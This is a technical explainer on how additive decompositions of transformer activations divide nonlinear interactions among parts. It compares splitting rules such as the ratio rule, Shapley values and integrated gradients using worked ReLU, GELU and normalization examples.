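# Splitting nonlinear interactions in additive decompositions of neural networks

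## What is being split, and why no division is forced

An additive decomposition of a neural network represents each activation (a vector or number computed between input and output) as a sum of parts. Each part is labelled with the input token or earlier network component it traces back to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, use such decompositions to work out how much each word of a prompt or each internal component contributed to a prediction. Linear operations preserve the decomposition because they can be applied to each part separately. But transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain nonlinear operations, whose output depends on the parts jointly. Continuing the decomposition past such an operation requires a splitting rule, which divides the output among the parts of the input,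 and many such rules are mathematically possible.

### The transformer block

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. It then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and a stack of blocks adds to it. Each block has two sublayers, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In GPT-2 and most later models, each sublayer takes a normalized copy of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream.

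Layer normalization produces that copy by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying each entry by a learned gain and adding a learned bias. RMSNorm, a variant that needs less compute, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both cases, the divisor is called the normalizer.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head moves information between positions. It multiplies the normalized vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For position i and each position j up to i, it takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, the query-key score, and scales it by a constant. Softmax then turns the scaled scores sᵢⱼ into positive weights that add up to 1:

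Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

These weights are the attention pattern. The head averages the values with them and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes W_down σ(W_up x), where x is the normalized vector. Each entry of the long vector W_up x is a neuron, and the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. The simplest activation function is ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z); GELU is similar but smooth. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector again and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

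### A sum that linear maps carry intact

Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus all the sublayer outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this fact and extends the sum to individual attention heads. Attention is usually described as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying the long vector by one output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the same product into a sum of separate head outputs.

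They worked mostly with attention-only models and set layer normalization and biases aside. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) included both in its decomposition of BERT, an older model that normalizes after each addition. It expressed BERT's output embedding as the sum of four terms: the input embedding, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the accumulated biases. The sum matched the actual embeddings to within 10⁻⁷.

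A part is any term of such a sum. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the sum. For example, the method in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) runs equally well with one part per token, per head or per neuron.

A linear map determines how its output divides among the parts of its input. If an activation is c₁ + c₂, then W(c₁ + c₂) = Wc₁ + Wc₂. The vector Wc₁ is both what the first part produces alone and what disappears from the output if that part is removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) makes the same point about layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides an output score layer by layer back to the inputs. In a purely linear network, LRP scores equal the change in output from leaving each input out. The split is unique once the analyst decides how to treat any bias, which belongs to neither c₁ nor c₂ and must be given its own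 label or shared between them.

### The smallest failure

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b come from two parts and −1 is the bias. If a = b = 1, the neuron outputs ReLU(0) = 0 with either a or b alone and ReLU(1) = 1 with both.

The interaction term measures what parts produce together beyond the sum of what each produces alone. For two parts and a function f it is

f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(0)

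which here comes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The entire output is interaction.

Most methods require completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to the actual output. Writers on backward methods call this conservation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines completeness relative to a baseline, or reference, which is the input that stands for "absent". The contributions must add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the reference. For the neuron, this means two numbers that sum to 1, such as ½ and ½, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2.

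Symmetry justifies an equal split only when a and b are equal. With a = 1.5 and b = 1, a alone gives 0.5, b alone gives 0, and together they give 1.5, which leaves 1 to divide between unequal parts. Crediting each part with the drop in output when it is removed does not settle the division either. In the original example, removing either a or b takes the output from 1 to 0, so each would be credited with 1, and the contributions would add up to twice the output.

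Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, proved that the amount of interaction is well defined: given a reference and a few modest axioms, a function breaks down in only one way into the effects of single inputs and the interactions of groups. A method that scores single inputs must then divide each interaction among the inputs in its group, and completeness requires only that the shares sum to 1. Their example is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs equal to 2 and zero as the reference. The Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over all orders of adding the inputs, gives each input half of the output. Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from the reference, gives x₁ a share of 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the second split more equitable, but someone who cares only that the output is zero when either input is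 zero has little reason to agree.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result for a wider range of methods in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. All fourteen methods compute weighted sums of independent effects and interaction effects, and they differ mainly in the weights. In their toy classifier, the score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. When all three objects are present, the Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time, gives the book 5 and, by the same calculation, the desk and the lamp 2 each, for a total of 9 when the score is only 5. Deng and colleagues propose three principles of fair allocation that exclude this double counting. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy all three principles but divide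 x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ differently.

The split depends as much on the reference value used for an absent part as on the rule for dividing the interaction. If "absent" means ½ for each part of the ReLU neuron instead of 0, then each part alone gives ReLU(1 + ½ − 1) = ½, both absent give 0, and the interaction term is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0. Each part then gets ½ without any further choice, but the reference value of ½ has to be justified.

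### Where a transformer mixes the parts

Four kinds of operation in the block raise this problem.

- The normalizer depends on the whole activation. If one part grows, the divisor usually grows with it, and every other part reaches the next sublayer smaller than before. Analysts often respond by freezing the normalizer, that is, holding it at its value from the actual run, so that what remains is linear. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, call layer normalization a linear map outright, which is true only under freezing. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies it as a particularly severe break of conservation for a method that multiplies gradients by inputs without freezing anything.
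- Products mix the parts of their factors: (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd, and each of the four terms needs two parts. A query-key score is a product of this kind, and so is an attention weight times a value. Models such as Llama 3.1 also multiply two projections of the same vector inside the MLP.
- Softmax puts every score into one denominator, so a higher score at one position lowers the weight at all the others. Parts of a single score mix too, since exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b).
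- The activation function mixes whatever parts reach a neuron, as in the ReLU example. Mickus and colleagues tested whether BERT's MLPs come close enough to linear for this not to matter. They fitted a linear map from each MLP's inputs to its outputs on almost 900,000 token embeddings, and it left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained.

### Forward and backward

A forward decomposition carries the parts from the input towards the output. In the token version of DePass, the embedding at position 5 is at first assigned entirely to token 5. Attention then moves portions of it to later positions, and at every layer each position holds one vector per input token. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tracks only two parts, a "relevant" one that stems from a chosen source and an "irrelevant" one that contains the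 rest. Because a forward method carries whole vectors, an analyst can measure a token's contribution at any layer and in any direction.

Backward propagation starts with a single score at the output, such as the logit of the predicted token, and divides it on the way back to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP as a backward decomposition with conservation at every layer. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) start with each component's contribution to the target logit and pass the credit back through earlier components to the embeddings. One backward pass computes the contributions of all inputs, but only for one target.

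A method has to choose a division whether it works forward or backward through the network. Suppose the ReLU neuron above feeds a logit with weight w. A forward method has to decide how much of the neuron's output of 1 to attribute to a and how much to b. A backward method receives a credit of w for the neuron and has to decide how much of it to give each input. If both use the same fractions, they assign a the same share of the logit. LRP's common rule for activation functions passes the credit through the ReLU unchanged, so the choice is made at the sum a + b − 1 just before it. Dividing the credit in proportion to the three terms gives w to a, w to b and −w to the bias. Leaving out the bias gives w/2 to each of a and b.

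The parts in DePass add up exactly to the model's hidden state, which Hong and colleagues present as a guarantee of faithfulness. They add up because the method divides each neuron's activation among the parts in shares that sum to 1. Any other shares that sum to 1 would reconstruct the hidden state just as exactly, so completeness does not determine which shares to use.

### From contributions to a circuit

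A circuit is the subgraph of components and edges that a researcher keeps as the explanation of a behaviour. In the definition that *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) adopts for its interpretability benchmark, the nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs, and an edge represents the flow of information between two of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a contest that used the benchmark, describes the goal as finding a minimal set of components necessary for the behaviour. Researchers usually score the components and keep those above a threshold, so a splitting rule that moves credit from one head to another can change which heads they keep.

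Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Alice", the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, averaged a difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

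Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these detect that "Bob" has occurred before. S-Inhibition heads pass this information to the queries of Name Mover heads, which then attend less to "Bob" and copy "Alice" to the output. They found the connections by path patching, replacing a head's output along chosen paths with its value on a sentence with other names and measuring the change in the logit difference. This method uses no splitting rule, so the circuit is a useful external check on decompositions. The check is imperfect because, by their own account, the circuit fails the most demanding of their tests.

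Chen and colleagues used the task to compare several backward methods on GPT-2 small. They looked at how much credit each method gives the second "Bob" for the prediction "Bob", measured against the logit of the correct name. AttnLRP, a version of LRP that divides credit between attention weights and values, gave it 2.1% of the prompt's total positive credit. CP-LRP, which treats the attention pattern as constant, gave it 26.2%. A gap in that direction is plausible because S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers through the attention pattern, and CP-LRP sends no credit through that pattern. They do not call either figure correct, since the comparison has no ground truth.

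## Choosing a rule for a function of a sum

The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP arises in attention, where several kinds of mixing happen at once. Splitting rules are easier to compare on an activation function, because its output depends only on the sum of the parts. A neuron computes g(s), where g is a fixed function, s = x₁ + … + xₙ, and xᵢ is the amount that part i adds to the neuron's input.

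GELU, for example, is defined as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones shrink almost to zero. If a neuron receives 2 from one part and −1 from another, its output is GELU(1) = 0.841. The first part alone would produce GELU(2) = 1.954, and the second alone GELU(−1) = −0.159. Since GELU(0) = 0, the interaction term is 0.841 − 1.954 + 0.159 = −0.954, which is larger in magnitude than the output itself.

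### Six rules and one neuron

The ratio rule gives part i the credit xᵢ·g(s)/s. This replaces the curve with a straight line from the origin to the point the neuron reached, here with slope 0.841. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) uses this line because it takes little compute and keeps the credits complete. For GELU, the slope g(s)/s is Φ(s), so the ratio rule holds Φ(s) fixed at its value from the actual run.

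The tangent line, usually called gradient times input, gives part i the credit xᵢ·g′(s). It describes small changes well, since increasing the first part by 1% raises the output by about 1% of that part's credit. But the tangent to GELU at 1 has slope 1.083 and meets the vertical axis at −0.242 instead of 0. No part is credited with that intercept, so the credits add up to 0.242 more than the output. In flat regions, the rule can miss an input's entire contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit.

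A fixed-order telescoping sum adds the parts one at a time and credits each with the change it causes:

g(x₁ + … + xₖ) − g(x₁ + … + xₖ₋₁)

The intermediate values cancel, so the credits always add up to g(s) − g(0). But the order strongly affects each part's credit. The part of size 2 gets 1.954 if it enters first and 1.000 if it enters second.

The Shapley split averages these changes over all n! orders. With two parts, each gets the mean of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

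Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path from the reference, while the tangent line uses only the slope at the end of the path. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws this contrast. With a zero reference, integrated gradients assigns part i the value xᵢ times the integral of g′(αs) for α from 0 to 1.

The remainder rule credits one part c with g(x_c) − g(0) and assigns everything else, including all interaction, to the remainder. This is equivalent to the telescoping sum with c first. The rule suits an analyst who wants to know what one part does on its own. However, applying it separately to each of the two parts gives credits of 1.954 and −0.159, which add up to 1.796, so they are not shares of one output.

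| Rule | Credit for 2 | Credit for −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | 1.683 | −0.841 | 0.841 |
| Tangent line | 2.167 | −1.083 | 1.083 |
| Fixed order, 2 first | 1.954 | −1.113 | 0.841 |
| Fixed order, −1 first | 1.000 | −0.159 | 0.841 |
| Shapley split | 1.477 | −0.636 | 0.841 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.683 | −0.841 | 0.841 |
| Remainder rule, 2 singled out | 1.954 | −1.113 (the rest) | 0.841 |
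| Remainder rule, −1 singled out | 1.000 (the rest) | −0.159 | 0.841 |

Totals come from unrounded values. Every rule gives the first part positive credit and the second part negative credit, but the size of the credit varies across rules by a factor of two for the first part and seven for the second.

### Integrated gradients and the ratio rule are the same here

For a function of a sum, the average slope in integrated gradients has a closed form. The derivative of g(x₁ + … + xₙ) with respect to any xᵢ is g′ of the sum, the same for every part. A fraction α of the way from zero to the actual input, the sum is αs. Therefore

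IGᵢ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ g′(αs) dα = xᵢ · (g(s) − g(0)) / s

If g(0) = 0, this is the ratio rule. When s = 0, the ratio g(s)/s is undefined, but the integral gives the natural value, xᵢ·g′(0).

The sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, equals ½ at 0, whereas ReLU and GELU equal 0 there. For parts 2 and −1, which sum to 1, the sigmoid's output is 0.731. The ratio rule splits all of this output, into 1.462 and −0.731, whereas integrated gradients splits only the rise of 0.231 above the reference value of ½, into 0.462 and −0.231. The ratio rule also becomes unstable when the sum s is near zero. At s = 0.01, it multiplies every part by about 50.

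For a reference with parts rᵢ and sum r, the same calculation gives

(xᵢ − rᵢ) · (g(s) − g(r)) / (s − r)

This is the Rescale rule of DeepLIFT, a backward method from 2017 that propagates differences between actual and reference activations. Deng and colleagues and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) both prove that Rescale and integrated gradients agree at a single layer. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) recounts that Rescale with a zero reference also equals gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. This holds because ReLU's slope at any nonzero s equals the slope of the line from the origin to the point on its graph at s.

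The different names have caused some confusion. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2023) splits GELU with integrated gradients from zero and contrasts this with the "coarse linear approximation" in DecompX. But at the activation function, the two methods multiply each part by the same number. The paper computes the integral numerically, though one division per neuron would have been enough. Any difference between the two methods' results on a whole model must come from something else, such as how they treat biases.

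The closed form depends on g only through g(s) and g(0), so the ratio rule gives the same split for GELU as for a straight line of slope 0.841. This is a weakness because removing the −1 raises the output by 1.113 on GELU but by only 0.841 on the line.

### The case for proportional shares

The best argument for the ratio rule comes from economics, where integrated gradients is called the Aumann-Shapley method and is used to divide a joint cost among buyers. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, review the theorem that it is the only cost-sharing method that satisfies four conditions. One of these requires proportional shares whenever the cost depends only on total demand. A neuron fits this case well, since one unit of input has the same effect whichever token it came from.

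The corresponding theorem for the Shapley split requires monotonicity, among other conditions, but not proportionality. Monotonicity means that if the cost never falls as a buyer's demand grows, a buyer who demands more must not end up with a smaller share. The ratio rule can violate this condition when parts have opposite signs, which often happens in activations but not among buyers, who never demand negative amounts. For example, if g = tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and the parts are 2 and −1, the ratio rule credits the first part with 1.523. If that part grows to 3, the output rises from 0.762 to 0.964, but the part's credit falls to 1.446. Under the Shapley split, its credit rises from 1.244 to 1.360.

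Neither theorem settles which rule to use for neural networks. Sun and Sundararajan suspect that both theorems carry over from costs to general attribution, but do not prove it. They also report that the economists Friedman and Moulin object to proportionality as a not very natural axiom, since it covers only a special set of cases.

Sun and Sundararajan prove when the two methods agree for every input and every reference. The function must be a sum of terms that each either depend on one variable or multiply different variables together, with no variable squared inside a product. A smooth function g of a sum meets this condition only if g is at most quadratic. GELU, tanh and the sigmoid are not, so an analyst who works with them has to choose between the two methods.

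### Averaging over orders in an LSTM

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, applied the Shapley split inside LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a memory through gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Their method, contextual decomposition, divides the network's state into a chosen phrase's contribution and everything else. For products of gates, it follows the idea behind the remainder rule and assigns interactions between the phrase and other words to the second part.

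The gates and updates apply a sigmoid or tanh to a sum, so the method first has to write tanh(y₁ + … + y_N) as a sum of N terms. Earlier work by Murdoch and Szlam had used a telescoping sum for terms with a natural order. In contextual decomposition the terms include the current word, the phrase's share of the previous state, the remaining share of that state, and a bias. Nothing puts these in an order, so Murdoch and colleagues averaged over all of them. For two terms, y₁ gets

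½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

There are never more than four terms, which means at most 24 orders.

They made one exception. When one of the terms was a bias, they used only orders in which the bias came first, because this improved their results. They give no further reason, but the earlier neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) with a = b = 1 illustrates a possible one. Averaging over all six orders of a, b and the bias gives 5/6 to a, 5/6 to b and −2/3 to the bias. With the bias first, a and b get ½ each and the bias gets 0. The bias is always present in the real network, and putting it first ensures that no token gets credit for activating a neuron without its bias.

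We cannot tell from the experiments how much the averaging helped, because the methods compared differ in much more than how they split tanh. On movie reviews, Murdoch and colleagues compared each method's word scores with the coefficients of a simple word-counting classifier. The correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients, and 0.49 for the earlier method of Murdoch and Szlam. On Yelp reviews, the earlier method did slightly better than contextual decomposition, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.52.

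With one part per token, averaging over orders soon becomes slow, because an exact calculation needs the neuron's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n parts. When Kobayashi and colleagues tested a very small version of BERT on a 15-token input, exact and sampled Shapley calculations each took more than 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short sentences, Shapley values and integrated gradients gave similar estimates of how much each component changed the mixing of tokens. That measure averages rank correlations over whole maps of token-to-token influence, so it could miss large changes in the credit given to a single token.

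### What the Shapley axioms exclude

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the parts, and the payoff v(S) is the neuron's output when only the parts in a set S are present. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out four axioms for the division in plain terms. Each axiom rules out particular alternatives, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

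- Completeness excludes the tangent line. It also excludes the Banzhaf value, which averages a part's effect over all subsets of the other parts with equal weight. If three parts produce an output only together, the Banzhaf value gives each of them a quarter, and a quarter of the output goes missing.
- The dummy axiom gives nothing to a part that never changes the output, whichever other parts are present. It excludes dividing the output equally among all parts. If a third part of size 0 joined the GELU example, equal division would give it 0.280.
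- Symmetry gives equal credit to two parts that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them. Fixed orders and the remainder rule fail here. If two parts each contribute 1 to a GELU neuron, the first to enter gets 0.841 and the second 1.113.
- Linearity requires that when an output is the sum of two functions, the credits for the two functions also add. It excludes dividing the output in proportion to what each part produces alone. In the GELU example that rule would give 0.916 and −0.074, and it satisfies the other three axioms.

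All four conditions are necessary. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, treated symmetry as implied by its other conditions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) refutes this with a counterexample. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with all three variables equal to 1, a method can meet the remaining conditions and still give x₃ all of the credit.

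The ratio rule satisfies completeness and linearity and gives equal credit to parts of equal size, but it violates the symmetry axiom. Let g(z) = ReLU(z − 2.5), with parts equal to 1 and 2. Neither part activates the neuron alone, and together they produce 0.5. The two parts therefore have the same marginal contributions, so the Shapley split gives each 0.25. The ratio rule gives 0.167 to the smaller part and 0.333 to the larger. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a weaker symmetry condition, which requires equal credit only if the variables play the same role in the function and have equal values. Integrated gradients satisfies this condition.

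The same paper considers the minimum of two inputs, 1 and 3, with zero as the reference. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, which determines the output, while the Shapley value gives half to each. The paper calls a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". The choice depends on whether a part's size should count when its presence or absence has the same effect as another part's.

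### Even shares and their critics

The proof that the Shapley value is unique also shows that it splits each interaction equally among the members involved. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a version that starts from unanimity games, in which the payoff is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Under the dummy axiom, anyone outside the group gets nothing. By symmetry the members' shares are equal, and by completeness they add up to 1, so each of k members gets 1/k. Any other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity extends the result to all games.

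Those weights are the effects of single parts and the interaction terms. The Shapley value therefore divides each interaction evenly among the parts involved. In the GELU example, each part gets its output alone plus half of −0.954, which gives 1.954 − 0.477 = 1.477 and −0.159 − 0.477 = −0.636.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove the same result for a finer breakdown that separates "and" interactions from "or" interactions. Their example of an "and" interaction is the phrase "raining cats and dogs". A model may recognise the meaning "heavy rain" only when all four words are present, so Zheng et al. consider it fair to give each word a quarter of the effect.

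Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, object that splitting an interaction equally can mislead about what would happen if one input changed. Their example is the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a reference of zero. The Shapley value gives each input a score of 1, but setting X₂ or X₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting X₁ to zero lowers it by only 1. They propose giving X₂ and X₃ a single joint score of 2.

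The objection applies to more than the Shapley value. As with the earlier ReLU neuron, the drops in output from removing each part do not add up to the output. For GELU they are 1.000 and −1.113, which total −0.113 instead of 0.841. The discrepancy equals the interaction term. Whenever two parts interact, any complete rule must give at least one of them a score that differs from the effect of removing it. Joint scores avoid the problem, but in a nonlinear function of a sum every part generally interacts with every other, so the whole neuron would get one score and could not be decomposed further.

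### What "absent" means

So far an absent part has contributed zero. Suppose instead that it contributes its average over many prompts, and that these averages are 1 for the first part and −1 for the second. The reference sum is still 0 and GELU(0) is 0, so there is still 0.841 to divide. But the second part now equals its reference value, so integrated gradients and the Shapley split both assign it 0 and assign the first part the full 0.841. Under a zero reference, the ratio rule assigned the second part −0.841.

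Such reversals also occur in practice. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem* finds that a feature with a large score under one reference can be irrelevant under another. Its scores describe a difference from the reference, so what they measure depends on which reference is chosen.

For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a neutral reference such as a black image. A neuron's input has no obvious neutral value. Kobayashi and colleagues chose zero because GELU(0) = 0, which leaves no unassigned remainder. This is a good bookkeeping reason, but it does not show that the neuron would receive zero if a token were missing. DeepLIFT runs a reference input through the network and uses the resulting activations as the reference at each layer, so only the reference input has to be chosen.

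Sivill and Flach describe another option, which is to fill in an absent variable with the values it tends to take given the variables present. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it can credit a variable that the function never uses. If the function is X₁ + X₃ and X₂ always equals X₃, X₂ gets credit because it predicts X₃.

Unrealistic inputs are a particular concern for the Shapley split, because it evaluates the function on mixtures of actual and reference values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns that such mixtures may never have occurred in training. If one attention head regularly writes −1 to partly cancel the 2 from another, the neuron may never receive 2 on its own, but GELU(2) still affects both heads' Shapley credit. The ratio rule uses only the actual sum and the reference.

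### How finely the analyst divides

The analyst also decides what counts as one part. Suppose the 2 came from two tokens that contributed 1 each. Under the ratio rule, each token gets 0.841, the pair still gets 1.683, and the −1 still gets −0.841. The ratio rule multiplies every part by the same number, so regrouping some parts never changes what the others get.

The Shapley split does not have this property. With parts 1, 1 and −1, the two positive parts get 0.773 each, or 1.546 together, whereas the undivided part got 1.477. The negative part's share moves from −0.636 to −0.704, although the part itself is unchanged. Its share now includes half of its interaction with each positive part and a third of the interaction among all three, instead of half of the single interaction between two parts.

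Zheng and colleagues call this a conflict of attributions and trace it to interactions that involve some but not all members of a group. They argue that analysts should accept it as a property of the model instead of forcing the scores to agree. The conflict still makes it harder to compare a decomposition by token with one by head, because a difference between the two may come from the grouping alone.

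Dividing the parts further brings the results of the two rules closer together. If the analyst cuts both 2 and −1 into halves, the two negative halves get a combined credit of −0.730. As the pieces become smaller, the combined credit of the negative pieces approaches −0.841, the value from the ratio rule. Sun and Sundararajan explain that this happens because, when the pieces are small, almost every random order adds the two parts at nearly the same rate, so the sum stays close to the straight path that integrated gradients follows.

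A compromise is to form a few groups, apply the Shapley split to the groups, and divide each group's credit among its parts in proportion to their contributions to the sum. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that both of DeepLIFT's rules have this form. Rescale uses one group, so it is the ratio rule when the reference is zero. RevealCancel uses two groups, one for positive and one for negative contributions. For parts 1, 1 and −1 it gives 0.739, 0.739 and −0.636, which accounts for the interaction between the two groups but not for any interaction within them. More groups would bring the result closer to the exact Shapley split, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

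### From one neuron to a network

Carrying parts through a network by applying a rule at each operation in turn does not always give the same result as applying that rule to the whole network at once. Two small networks show this, each with inputs a = b = c = 1, a zero reference, and biases that are always present.

The first network is a single neuron, ReLU(a + b + c − 2). It outputs 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 when any is missing, so the Shapley value gives each input ⅓.

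The second network has two layers, computing h = ReLU(a + b − 1) and then ReLU(h + c − 1). For inputs between 0 and 1 it computes the same function as the first, so the Shapley value of the whole network is still ⅓ for each input. Applying the Shapley split layer by layer gives a different result. The output is zero if either h or c is zero, so each gets ½. Similarly, h is zero if either a or b is zero, so they split its ½ equally. The final credits are ¼ for a, ¼ for b and ½ for c, which gets more only because it enters one layer later.

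Applied layer by layer, the ratio rule also gives ¼, ¼ and ½, whereas integrated gradients on the whole network gives ⅓ to each input. The two rules therefore agree for a single function of a sum, but not in general for a stack of them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* attributes the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not for finite differences. The rules can differ only when there are several inputs, as in this example, because the ratios of finite differences cancel along a single chain of numbers.

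*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* proposed Deep SHAP, which approximates a network's Shapley values by computing Shapley values for small components and multiplying them backwards through the network. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* criticises this because the credits then depend on how the parameters are arranged as well as on the function they compute, so the axioms' guarantees no longer hold. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) accordingly classes DeepLIFT's scores as biased estimates of the network's Shapley values.

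*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) defends the approximation because it takes about as much compute as one backward pass and its credits still add up to the correct total. The dependence on arrangement is also less clearly a fault in circuit analysis, since someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer may want different explanations for the two small networks. But c gets extra credit because of its position in the network, and the Shapley axioms do not justify that credit, since they apply to each neuron separately.

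## Carrying the parts through layer normalization

A neuron's output depends on a single sum, but each entry of a normalized vector depends on every entry of the input. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes freezing the normalizer as the most common way to handle this dependence. Freezing always gives a complete split, but it leaves out one kind of effect that is sometimes large.

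### Only the normalizer couples the parts

For a vector x, the two common forms of normalization are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, with σ = √(mean of (xₕ − μ)² + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/ρ, with ρ = √(mean of xₕ² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the entries xₕ, γ is the learned gain, β is the learned bias, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero.

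Subtracting the mean is linear, so centring x = x₁ + x₂ gives the same result as centring x₁ and x₂ separately and adding them. Multiplying by the gain is also linear, and the bias is a constant that belongs to no part. The normalizer, σ or ρ, is therefore the only quantity that depends on all the parts together. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that the centring, gain and bias can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which both forms reduce to dividing a vector by one number. Since σ is the root mean square of the centred vector, whatever holds for RMSNorm also holds for layer normalization after centring.

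### Freezing step by step

To freeze the normalizer, the analyst runs the model once and records σ at every normalization and token position. The parts then go through each normalization as follows.

1. Subtract from each part its own mean.
2. Divide each part by the recorded σ of the whole sum.
3. Multiply each part by the gain.
4. Give the bias a label of its own, or share it among the parts.

The results add up to the actual output because the parts' means add up to μ and every part has the same divisor:

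Σₖ γ ⊙ (xₖ − μₖ)/σ + β = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

The split reconstructs the run exactly because it uses the σ recorded from that run. An error can arise only when someone uses the split to predict a different run, such as one with a part missing.

Modarressi and colleagues follow these steps in DecompX and divide the bias among the parts in proportion to the absolute value of each part's dot product with the bias. Mickus and colleagues keep the biases in a separate term, along with the subtracted means, although each mean is a sum of the parts' own means and could be divided exactly. By their measure, this term makes up as much as 23% of BERT's output embedding, and some of that may belong to the other parts.

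### A two-dimensional example

Suppose RMSNorm has a gain of 1 and a negligible ε, and the parts are (3, 0) and (1, 4). They add up to (4, 4), whose root mean square is 4, so the output is (1, 1). Freezing divides both parts by 4, which gives (0.75, 0) and (0.25, 1). This is the same split the ratio rule gives in each coordinate. In the first coordinate, for example, the first part supplies 3 of the 4 and gets three quarters of the output.

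Removing the first part leaves the vector (1, 4), which has a root mean square of 2.915, so the output becomes (0.343, 1.372). The second coordinate rises from 1 to 1.372 even though the removed part had a zero there, and this effect is zero in the frozen split.

The Shapley split records that the first part lowers the second coordinate when the second part is present. The first part alone gives (1.414, 0), and adding it to the second part changes the output by (0.657, −0.372). The first part's share is the average of the two, (1.036, −0.186). Its second coordinate is half of −0.372 because the first part alone contributes 0 there. The same calculation gives the second part (−0.036, 1.186).

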